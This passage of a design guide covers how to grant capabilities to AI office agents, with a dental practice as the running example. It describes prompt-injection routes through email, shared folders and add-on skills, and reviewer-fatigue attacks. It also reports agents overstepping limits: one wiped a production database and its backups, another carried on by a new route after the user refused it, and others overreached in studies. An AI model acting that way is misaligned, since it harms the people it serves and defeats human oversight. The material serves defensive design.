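5. **Report only the difference**, which includes any combination that the new capability completes and any existing one that it makes worse.

Without labels, the designer would have to judge every combination separately. Twelve tools make 66 pairs and 220 triples. In Afsar's random sample, the median MCP server had 8 tools. Two servers of that size would have 16 tools together, which make 560 triples. The top 5% of servers had about 46 tools or more, and 46 tools make 15,180 triples.

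Invariant Labs (2025), a security company, argues that a proper check must consider all possible combinations of tools, since an agent may use any of them together. Its scanner, MCP-scan, labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its content is and whether it could leak data, then looks for dangerous sequences. With such labels, a person needs to judge each tool only once, and software can check the combinations.

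A missing label can hide a dangerous combination, so labels should be added in doubtful cases. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a language model that read tool descriptions found 98.0% of the tools that human reviewers considered risky, while 14.5% of the tools it flagged were false alarms. That balance is reasonable for a first draft of the labels, because a person can remove a false alarm more easily than notice a missing label.

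#### What to put in the pool

Meta's rule counts properties within a session, but planted instructions can persist into later sessions. Suppose the practice has one assistant that reads email and saves notes to a shared folder, and another that reads the folder and the patient calendar and sends reminders. On Monday, the first assistant copies an attacker's instruction into a note. On Tuesday, the second assistant reads the note and follows the instruction. If the designer assumes that the folder contains only trusted text and checks each assistant separately, neither has a complete trifecta.

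*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes how memory, stored documents and messages between agents make such attacks possible. In some, the malicious behaviour appears only when pieces from several agents are combined. A single agent's memory can also combine pieces from different sessions. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), mbgsec's commentary on Meta's rule, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. For this check, "change state" should include internal state, at least if the agent can save something it will read in a later session.

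Pooling everything that shares a folder will sometimes produce false alarms, for example when the folder contains only files the manager wrote. Software can reduce these by tracking where each file's contents came from, as Microsoft's *Information flow control* proposes. Without this tracking, the designer should assume that a shared folder may contain text from any source that writes to it.

#### Finding combinations that get worse

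Suppose the assistant already has the full trifecta, including the ability to send email, and then asks to open a folder of medical histories. A check that looks only for newly completed combinations would not flag this request, even though it makes the possible theft much more serious.

To catch this, software can count the routes by which data could leave. If *u* tools read untrusted content, *p* tools read private data and *s* tools can send data out, the number of routes is

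*u* × *p* × *s*

One tool can count in more than one group. The practice's inbox is a source of both untrusted content and private data, and the calendar adds more private data, so *u* = 1 and *p* = 2. Before the assistant can send email, *s* = 0 and there are no routes. Letting it send email raises *s* to 1 and creates two routes. Adding the folder of medical histories would raise *p* to 3 and create a third.

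The count identifies new routes but doesn't measure their risk, because one route to medical histories matters more than ten routes to opening hours. The software should then combine the new routes into one result that names the most sensitive data involved.

#### When to run the check again

The designer should run the check for every new grant and whenever an existing connector changes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that accepting an MCP server usually means accepting every tool it offers, including any it adds later.

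A change from "ask" to "allow" also needs a check, even though the agent gets no new scope. Under Meta's rule, approving each draft is one way to remove property C, so turning off that approval brings C back. Robb's "Allow Always" was this kind of change. A check then could have found that Muse had a private address in its template and could now send it to strangers without asking.

### Combinations that do other kinds of damage

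The check can only find combinations on its list. Besides data theft and the accidental disclosure in Robb's case, a designer should include at least these four:

| Combination | Ingredients | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a stranger's word | Untrusted content and a tool that pays out money | MCP-scan's documentation |
| Losing records and backups together | Power to delete both | A real incident at PocketOS |
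| Acting unattended inside accounts | A schedule and stored passwords | Inference from how products such as Muse work |
| Gaining capabilities without approval | Power to install tools or change its own settings | Inference from published accounts of changing tools and malicious add-ons |

**Spending on a stranger's word.** MCP-scan's documentation calls the general form a "destructive toxic flow", which needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do permanent damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. Someone might email the practice claiming to have cancelled a visit and asking for the deposit back. The email could contain a planted instruction or an ordinary lie that the assistant acts on. No private data has to leave the practice, so a check for the trifecta alone wouldn't catch this.

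In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials during a routine task in a test environment, then deleted the database and its backups with a single command that took nine seconds.

gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) explains how one command could do so much. The cloud provider, Railway, stored the backups in the same place as the data, so deleting one deleted both. The agent used a stored access token that the company had created for routine work on web domains, without realizing that it also allowed deletion. The newest backup that the company could still recover was three months old. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage, although PC Gamer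 reports that the story ended well with Railway's help.

The same loss could result from two separate requests. Suppose the practice lets its assistant delete calendar entries, knowing that a weekly copy is stored in a shared folder. Months later, the manager lets the assistant tidy that folder. The second request looks minor, but if the assistant deletes the copies, the practice can no longer restore entries deleted by mistake. The check should therefore cover whether a new capability could remove the means of undoing mistakes made with an existing one.

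**Acting unattended inside accounts.** Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, and it can use stored passwords without the model seeing them. Hiding the passwords makes them harder to steal, but the agent can still act inside the accounts they open. An agent that misunderstands a task at midnight could repeat the mistake until someone checks in the morning. Muse limits this danger by asking before purchases. A product that lets the operator switch off all such questions would lack that protection.

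An agent that can install connectors without approval could pass the check today and later add the capability that completes a dangerous combination. The check should therefore count every capability such an agent could add as one it already has. Add-ons can also contain planted instructions. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) reports that attackers can hide them in "skills", which are packages that teach an agent how to do a task.

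### The dental practice's two requests

The practice's current request and its later one produce different results:

| Stage | Labels in the pool | What the check reports |
|---|---|---|
| Now: reads the inbox, calendar and contact details | Untrusted content, private data | No complete combination |
| Adds sending email to any address | The same, plus sends data out | Completes the trifecta; also allows accidental disclosure |
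| Later adds refunds | The same, plus spends money | Adds spending on a stranger's word |

The result for the current setup holds only if the assistant has no hidden way to send data. If its chat window loads images from any website, the trifecta is already complete. The designer should test for this before treating email as the first way for data to leave.

The refund request needs a second warning about data theft only if refunds give the assistant a new way to send data. A refund form might include a note that the recipient can read, and the assistant could put patient details in it even if the provider had restricted its email. This is another reason to label a tool by the most it can do.

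The software should compare each request with the capabilities the assistant has at the time, because the manager may not approve the requests in this order. If she refuses to let the assistant send email but later allows refunds, a stranger's message in the inbox could still lead it to issue a refund.

### Ranking the results and deciding when to block

A busy office assistant may produce several results for one request, so the designer needs to rank them. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) offers a starting point by rating individual tools from 1 to 5 based on how far their effects reach, whether those effects can be undone and how sensitive the data is. A read-only tool with no side effects gets 1, access to sensitive data gets 3, an irreversible action gets 4, and large-scale harm or severe loss of privacy gets 5.

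A combination of capabilities needs its own rating because it can be more dangerous than any one of them. Reading the patient calendar might be rated 3 and sending one email 4, but an agent that can do both could send the whole patient list to a criminal, which would be rated 5.

The designer should also consider exposure, meaning how easily an outsider or an ordinary mistake could cause the harm. Anyone who knows the practice's address can put text in its inbox, so exposure there is high. It would be much lower for a folder that only the manager can write to. For the practice, the ranking might look like this:

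| Result | Severity | Can the practice undo it? | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of patient data by email | High, could affect every patient | No | Anyone can email the practice | Block unrestricted sending |
| Refund on a stranger's word | Medium, depends on the payment limit | Only if the recipient pays it back | Anyone can email the practice | Block automatic refunds; ask about each one |
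| Details sent to the wrong patient | Usually medium, affects one or a few people | No | An ordinary mistake is enough | Warn |

These ratings are judgments, and a clinic that treats more sensitive conditions might rate the last result as high.

A warning makes sense if the manager has information that the software lacks. She can judge whether faster rebooking is worth an occasional misdirected reminder. But she can't estimate how often a planted instruction will get past the assistant's model, and her approval doesn't make the attack less likely to work. The designer should therefore block a combination if the harm would be severe and irreversible, an outsider could cause it, and no enforced limit would prevent it. Muse has some restrictions of this sort. At launch, it couldn't log into bank, medical or tax accounts, according to The Conversation's *Meta wants AI agents to handle your daily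 tasks*.

The provider can block a combination without refusing the whole request. It could offer the practice a narrower version, in which the provider's software checks every recipient against the patient list and removes images and links from outgoing messages. An attacker could then no longer have the list sent to an outside address, provided the assistant can't add people to the list. Otherwise, the attacker could have the assistant add that address first.

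Even in this version, a patient could plant an instruction and receive other patients' details, and the assistant could still write to the wrong person. The provider could reduce both risks by limiting the assistant to fixed message templates and having software outside the model fill in the patient's own name and appointment. A patient with an unusual question would then have to wait for the front desk.

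If the practice needs messages in free text, the manager can approve each one before it goes out. That satisfies Meta's rule, but it only works if she reads them. Meta gives a user "blindly confirming a warning" as an example of how a design that follows the rule can still fail. Restricting recipients and using templates would protect patients even when she has no time to read carefully.

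## Deciding which requests should reach the operator

A manager who has to approve every email may soon stop reading them. The designer therefore has to decide which requests she should see and what should happen to the rest.

A request for a new capability should nearly always reach the operator, unless the combination check has already ruled it out. Such requests are rare, and she is responsible for what follows. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for example, the company's browser agent needs explicit permission to grant an authorization or change permission settings, whichever mode the user has chosen. It is harder to decide how to handle the thousands of individual actions that the assistant may take after she approves.

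### Five ways to handle an action

| Option | When it fits | Example at the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | The harm would be severe and permanent, or the practice never needs the action | Emailing the patient list to an outsider |
| Allow silently | The action stays inside the practice's accounts and changes nothing important | Looking up a free slot |
| Allow with undo | Someone would notice a mistake in time, and reversing it would restore everything | Moving a calendar entry before anyone has told the patient |
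| Automated review | There are too many actions to ask about, and a second model can recognize a bad one | Stopping a reply that contains other patients' phone numbers |
| Ask the operator | She knows something the software doesn't, and the question is rare enough for her to read it | Refunding a deposit after a disputed cancellation |

The designer should first consider which actions to forbid, because an action that nobody needs can be blocked without involving a reviewer or asking the operator. Asking the operator should be the last option, because it uses up their attention.

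Real products mix these options. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that works in the background, requires approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even with approval. Claude in Chrome is stricter about purchases, which Anthropic prohibits in every mode. The difference may come from how Duet pays. Inc. Russia reports that it uses a virtual card and that the user confirms each expense. A payment limit outside the model can make it reasonable to ask the operator to approve an action that would otherwise be too dangerous to allow.

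*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes another option, the "watch mode" in OpenAI's web agent, Operator. In this mode, the agent works on sensitive sites, such as email, only while the user actively supervises it. That could suit a one-time job, but it might save a manager little time on a regular task such as sorting her inbox, because she would have to watch the agent throughout.

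According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's agent for programmers can read and search files without automated review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, since programmers can check and reverse those edits. An email assistant is more exposed to planted instructions, but asking the manager before it opens each message wouldn't help, since she can't see what the message contains beforehand either. The designer should instead control what the assistant can do after reading.

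"Allow with undo" depends on someone noticing the mistake. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the person can cancel. A similar delay could hold back an email, but this only helps if someone checks the held messages.

### When a question is worth asking

Browser designers faced the same problem before AI agents existed. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt* gives four reasons for avoiding prompts:

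- The website's developer decides when to show the prompt, and often shows it as soon as the page opens, before the user knows what it's for.
- Most capabilities beyond the familiar ones, such as the camera, are technical and hard to explain.
- Users think about what they want to accomplish, while prompts ask about capabilities.
- A prompt interrupts people, so it can give only a little detail.

Chromium's example is a website that requests a list of the fonts installed on a computer. The list can be distinctive enough to help track the user across the web, but the request sounds harmless, and few people could work out the risk from a yes-or-no question. Chromium suggests a font picker instead, in which the browser displays the fonts, the user chooses one, and the browser shares only that one with the website. The user had to choose a font anyway, so the step doesn't feel like a security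 check.

The practice could do something similar with a cancelled slot. The software could show the manager the four people on the waiting list and let her tick the ones to contact, instead of asking whether the assistant may email patients about Thursday. Ticking a name would give the assistant permission to email that person, and the software could block emails to anyone else.

Chromium also recommends smaller grants, such as access to a single file or one-time access, and controls that users switch on when they want a feature. It finds prompts work well when people can judge whether a capability is useful to them, can see how someone might abuse it, and get a clear signal when it's in use. The camera is a good example because most people understand why a video call needs it and how someone could use it to spy on them.

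Sending email only partly meets these conditions. The manager can judge whether reminders are useful and can imagine a rude or mistaken message, but she probably won't imagine a stranger's email that makes the assistant collect phone numbers. She also won't know when the assistant sends email unless the provider shows her.

According to Chromium, one sign of a good question is that some people say yes and others reasonably say no. If nearly every manager approves a certain kind of request, either the requests are harmless or the managers have stopped reading them. The provider should find out which, and in either case it probably shouldn't keep asking in the same way.

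### How people stop reading

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Fewer than half believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

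These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be worse. The participants also understood software far better than a dental manager would, so knowing what a request means evidently isn't enough to keep people reading it.

Some people switch off the approval questions. Of 290 reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval of everything.

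An approval system can therefore become less safe by asking more questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that passes five actions a day to a person and another that passes five hundred. The second appears to have more human oversight but has a worse outcome, because each question makes the reviewer a little more likely to approve the next one without looking. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not a test on people, so designers can't use it to determine how many questions are too many.

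Attackers may learn to exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone could send the practice dozens of odd but innocent emails that each lead to a question for the operator, and then send a malicious one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. A provider could occasionally show the manager a fake request that she ought to refuse. This would show whether she was still reading the requests, but it would also add to the number she has to review.

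### Anthropic's comparison of people and automated review

If people stop reading permission prompts, a second model could check the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares the two approaches. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

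The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that automated review missed, so if both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, the total blocked would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, because most testers who saw the dangerous command near the start approved it too. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking through prompts, or cared less because the systems weren't theirs.

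In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for a single permission. The difference suggests that people engage more with a question about the whole job. The 39% doesn't measure how much danger they catch, because people often reject a plan when they want the work done differently. The practice's assistant could present one plan for filling Thursday's slot, including the patients and the message, instead of asking about four separate emails.

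Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used automated review. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

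Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the comparison covers only programmers' commands, but Willison still found the main result easy to believe. In his response to the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated review let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the dental practice, that means restricting who can receive email before deciding who should review it.

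On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. People like the dental manager will therefore be using a system whose published test results come from Claude Code. Anthropic does advise more caution for some of the work she would delegate. In its browser guide, it advises users to stay close, or consider switching to manual approval, when a task involves money or messages sent in their name. In Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, the owner approves anything that "sends, posts, or pays".

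### Yan's experiment with people outside software

Yan's experiment is closer to the manager's situation. The participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of inbox tasks and an airport trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

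After exclusions, Yan analyzed data from 113 people in three groups. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequence categories.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
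| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | About 40% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst, mainly because few of them allowed or blocked actions outright. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant then asked for approval, and participants usually gave it. They approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

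The problem is clearest in the rules about private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" couldn't have known what the assistant would try, so keeping the decision open was understandable. But a person who picks "ask" as the cautious middle option may lose protection that "never" would have provided.

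People in the standing-rules group also approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved each action. Setting the rules may have made them more trusting, or the most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so not seen those requests. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A provider that asks customers whether they feel in control would therefore learn little about how well its approval system protects them.

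The groups weren't fully random because Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the people recruited before this change, standing rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, similar to the adjusted gap of 20.1 points in the full sample. But only 16 of those people were in the standing-rules group. In the full sample, the difference between standing rules and automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

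### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Automated review did far better than people in Anthropic's study but slightly worse in Yan's. The results differ mainly because Anthropic's reviewing model blocked an action itself when it found a problem, while Yan's could only allow an action or pass it to the participant.

Yan's model flagged all 7 overreach actions and passed them to participants, who approved them 46.1% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the tasks required.

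In Anthropic's data, the automated review and the testers caught 137 of the same commands. If the review had sent the testers only the 937 commands it found suspicious, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have refused just those 137, or 13.0% of the total. A good detector achieves little if a person approves most of what it finds, though the testers might have paid more attention to a few flagged commands than to a long series of routine ones.

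The two studies also asked people to refuse different things. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while some of the overreach in Yan's study was arguably helpful. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested. Excluding that action, the group's blocking rate rises from 59.6% to 67.6%. Some people may also have been happy to buy the $12 travel insurance, even though it counted as overreach.

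Yan's participants considered only 18 actions, more than a third of which were overreach, so the participants had little time to tire and were often reminded that the assistant could go too far. In real use, an operator may see hundreds of harmless requests between two bad ones.

The choice between blocking an action and asking the manager about it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The front desk can send a wrongly blocked reminder by hand, but nobody can recall an email full of patient details once the manager has mistakenly approved it. Automated review should therefore block apparent data theft without asking her. It should pass an action to her only when it's unclear whether she would want it, as with an unusual but plausible refund.

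### Learning the operator's answers

Software could predict what the operator would say and answer for her, instead of judging whether an action is dangerous. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for one type of decision, whether an assistant may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They collected valid answers from 203 participants about imaginary tasks in areas such as travel, health and finance. Their system combined a language model, which saw a person's earlier answers, with a method that looks for other people who answered similarly.

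The system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. It was confident about only a quarter of the requests, and its accuracy on those was 94.4%. It allowed 15.2% of the sharing that people had refused.

About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so the 85.1% should be compared with the 69% that a program would score by always predicting sharing. Wu and colleagues' system was right 66.9% of the time when it had no record of a person's earlier answers. It did much better once it had some, including a gain of 10.8 percentage points from answers about just one to four tasks. The test left out "ask me next time" answers and kept only "always" and "never", so it didn't cover the undecided cases, where an operator would most want help.

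Predictions were least accurate for some of the data that matters most, at 59.1% for payment details and 61.9% for personal identification numbers. In most of these errors, the system refused to share data that the person would have shared, which would annoy the manager more than it would endanger her patients.

Even accurate predictions of people's decisions can reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A system trained on those answers would learn to share unnecessary data.

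In Salerno and colleagues' study, participants approved familiar requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so repeated approval at work may not show what someone wants. If the manager approves forty emails on a busy Monday, the software shouldn't treat those approvals as permission to send later emails without her approval.

Yan suggests a safer way to use past answers. After a person approves several requests for the same recipient, the software could offer a narrow rule covering that recipient, which the person would have to confirm. At the dental practice, it might offer to send routine supply orders to the usual supplier without asking each time. The manager could accept that rule when work is quiet, and messages to anyone new would still need approval.

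### What the catch rates would mean over a year

Suppose the practice's assistant makes 40 requests on each of 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, and 10 of them are dangerous. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the dangerous requests, the number that get through is

10 × (1 − *c*)

At the testers' average rate, that is 10 × (1 − 0.136), or about 8.6. At the automated review's rate, it is 10 × (1 − 0.89), or 1.1. The other published rates give a wide range:

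| Who decides | Share caught | Dangerous requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Anthropic's testers on average | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Yan's participants who approved each action | 59.6% | 4.0 |
| Automated review of real overreach inside Anthropic | 83% | 1.7 |
| Automated review of the testers' planted commands | 89% | 1.1 |

The 83% comes from Anthropic's earlier evaluation, published in March 2026, and rests on only 52 actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked for an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) but didn't mention overwriting the project's history. The same mistake could happen with an office assistant told to "sort out Thursday".

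Each approach also has a drawback. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each, which would add up to 22 hours over 10,000 requests. Anthropic's automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in the March evaluation. At that rate, it would block about 40 of the practice's harmless requests a year, or fewer than one a week.

None of these is a forecast for the practice, because the 10 dangerous requests are an assumption and nobody has measured the real number for a dental office. One planted instruction could also lead to a hundred similar emails, and a reviewing model that misses the first will probably miss the others. The losses would then come all at once instead of spread over the year.

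The manager could do better than Anthropic's testers because emails are easier for her to read than some commands were for them, and she would notice that Mrs. Patel's crown appointment was last week. She also risks losing her patients' trust, while the testers had nothing to lose. But a harmful email can look ordinary, and she has to review it while running a waiting room.

The automated review could do worse at the practice than it did on code. To make it harder to manipulate, Anthropic designed the version it described in March to receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tools' results. A reviewer built this way could check that the assistant was about to tell a patient to come at 3 p.m., but not what time the calendar gave. Ordinary software can compare the two times and should do so before any model reviews the message. Duet uses the same classifier as Claude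 Code, according to Inc. Russia, but adds another to protect sensitive data and sends out health details only on the user's direct instruction.

### What a refusal should cover

The designer also has to decide what happens after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach.

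For example, the manager might refuse to let the assistant email a patient about an unpaid bill. If she only disliked the wording, the assistant could offer a new draft. If she didn't want the assistant to discuss the bill at all, sending a text message instead would ignore her decision. She needs a way to say which she meant, and the provider's software has to apply her answer to every tool the assistant could use to contact the patient.

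Automated review has the same difficulty. When it blocks an action in Claude Code, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software goes back to asking the user for approval. That is reasonable for a programmer watching the work, but at the practice it could give a busy manager a series of questions just when something has gone wrong. Stopping the task and leaving it for the front desk would be safer.

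### Decisions for the dental practice

The table sorts the assistant's likely actions and includes two capabilities the practice might add later. It assumes the narrower email access described earlier, in which the provider's software checks every recipient against the patient list. Most of the 40 daily requests would be lookups and routine reminders, so the manager would see only a few questions a day.

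| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox, look up a slot or write a draft | Allow silently | Nothing leaves the practice |
| Send a reminder from a fixed template | Allow silently, after software has matched the patient, date and time to the calendar | The check is exact, and a question would add little |
| Answer a patient's routine question in free text | Automated review blocks other patients' details, then the manager approves the draft | The review can spot a leak, and she can spot a wrong answer |
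| Offer a cancelled slot to several patients | Ask once, with the list of patients and the message | One plan is easier to judge than several separate emails |
| Write to an address that isn't on the patient list | Forbid, and leave the message for the front desk | A planted instruction could use this route to steal data |
| Move a calendar entry, if the practice later allows it | Allow with undo until someone tells the patient | The practice can restore the entry, but can't undo a patient's wasted trip |
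| Refund a deposit, once the practice allows refunds | Ask each time, and forbid any amount above the deposit | The manager knows whether the visit was really cancelled |
| Add a patient's address, install a connector or change its own permissions | Forbid | Any of these could remove the other limits |
| Request a new capability, or a change from "ask" to "allow" | Run the combination check, then ask | It's rare, and it changes what the assistant can do from then on |

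## Writing the approval screen

The dental manager gets so few requests for new capabilities that she can spend a minute on each. The screen has to make clear in that time what she would be agreeing to. Phone and browser makers have written similar screens for years, and researchers have measured how people misread them.

### How people read phone permissions

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list that Android then showed before installing an app. The list covered everything the app could access, and users could either accept all of it or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. Of the 24 whose attention they could judge, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 had never noticed it, including 2 who thought the page was legal terms.

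In the survey, 302 people answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 got all three right. Of the answers, 21% were completely correct, but 53% included at least one correct choice. Many people evidently knew roughly what a permission was about but misjudged how much it allowed. The manager could make the same mistake with "Send email on your behalf".

The wrong answers point to problems that a designer can avoid:

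- **Large headings.** Android printed a general heading in large type above a specific label in small type. Under the heading "Services that cost you money", one label explained that the app could call phone numbers. About 32% of people thought it could charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it could place calls.
- **Reading and changing.** About 11% thought that permission to read the calendar let an app add events.
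- **Abbreviations.** When the label used "SMS" for text messages, 38.5% thought the permission included reading email.

Felt and colleagues suspect that people relied on the headings. If so, consequence categories could also mislead operators when used as headings. "Spend money" works as the name of a standing rule, but in large type above a request to refund deposits, it could suggest that the assistant would be allowed to buy things. The largest text should describe the particular request.

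### What happens when an app gives a reason

Phones now mostly ask for permission while an app is running, when it needs something. *Understanding User Consent Choices* (Elbitar, 2025) examined how the timing of a request and the stated reason affect people's answers. In an experiment first published in 2021, 473 US online workers tried mock-ups of real apps. They granted 74% of requests made at the start without a reason, and 92% of those made in context with a reason. The reason had a larger effect than the timing.

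That doesn't show that people decided better, because Elbitar had picked a reasonable purpose for every app and so didn't test whether people would reject a bad one. Participants also felt better informed when they saw a reason, yet they recalled its content correctly in only 49% of their answers.

Elbitar's next experiment, with 960 people from 31 countries, compared wordings. A promise not to collect or transfer personal data raised the odds of approval by 43%, although participants had no way to check it. A reminder that they could change their minds later raised the odds by 28%. A line referring them to a privacy policy made them feel slightly better informed, though it added no information.

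Elbitar and colleagues at Google compared websites' explanations of permission requests with Chrome's records of how users responded. On sites that covered the page with an explanation before or during the browser's prompt, the approval rate was 41 percentage points higher than on sites with no explanation. Sites also differ in other ways, such as reputation, so the explanation may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a company that judges its approval screen by how many people press "Allow" will be tempted to make it more persuasive instead of clearer.

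### What carries over to agents

Dental managers will probably misread approval screens in the same ways phone users misread permission requests, because both groups read headings and abbreviations similarly. The benefit of asking in context is less certain. A phone app typically requests camera access just after the user taps a camera button, but an agent may need a new capability when the manager is with a patient and has forgotten the task.

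Although an agent's needs are hard to predict, Wu and colleagues think that asking for permission at installation could still suit connecting an account through OAuth. The practice's email request is one such connection, so the manager must judge a broad permission before she has seen anyone use it, a difficulty that Felt and colleagues found.

Reviews of an assistant also help the manager less than app reviews helped phone users, because they can't include much about the particular set of tools and patient data she has connected to it. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 71% of people had read reviews before their last installation, and some participants in the lab had learned from reviews what a permission was for.

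Phone research also includes larger and longer studies. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 Android users in 10 countries for 30 days, recording how they answered requests on their own phones. The most relevant experiment on agents had 80 volunteers in sessions of about 20 minutes.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment, which tested how much information people need. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens to judge six harmless and six harmful actions by an agent. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The recipient and file name looked fine, but the file the agent was about to send contained the raw invoices.

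| What the screen showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the result of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

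Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The gain from reorganizing them is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. People refused slightly more harmless actions as the screens became more detailed. Even on the best screen, they still approved about a quarter of the harmful actions, so a good screen can't replace enforced limits.

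The volunteers were judging single actions, so the numbers may not apply to a grant that lasts for months. The extra reading time matters less for a grant, because the manager makes that decision only a few times a year. Reviewing 40 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take her 22 minutes.

### What to include, and in what order

| Item | Why the manager needs it |
|---|---|
| Who is asking | She can spot a request from a product she doesn't recognize |
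| What becomes possible | She needs the most the capability allows, which may go well beyond the current task |
| Which data and people it reaches | She is deciding for her patients as well as herself |
| The worst plausible result | She can imagine a rude email, but probably not a stolen patient list |
| What she can undo | She should be more careful when a mistake is permanent |
| What stays impossible | She might otherwise refuse because she thinks the request covers more than it does |
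| How long it lasts and how to end it | The permission will outlive the task she has in mind |

This order lets the manager read what she is agreeing to and what could go wrong before anything reassuring. In Elbitar's wording experiment, telling people they could change their minds made them more willing to approve. The manager needs to know how to end the grant, but she should read about the possible harm first.

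The approval screen should state, in one sentence, the worst result that could realistically happen at the practice. If the combination check has found several, the designer should use the one it ranked highest. A harm that depends on several capabilities takes more care to explain, but the screen should at least state the outcome.

The items on undoing an action and tracing what happened also reflect what users want. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Lay operators have at least as much reason to care about all three.

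#### What goes behind "more"

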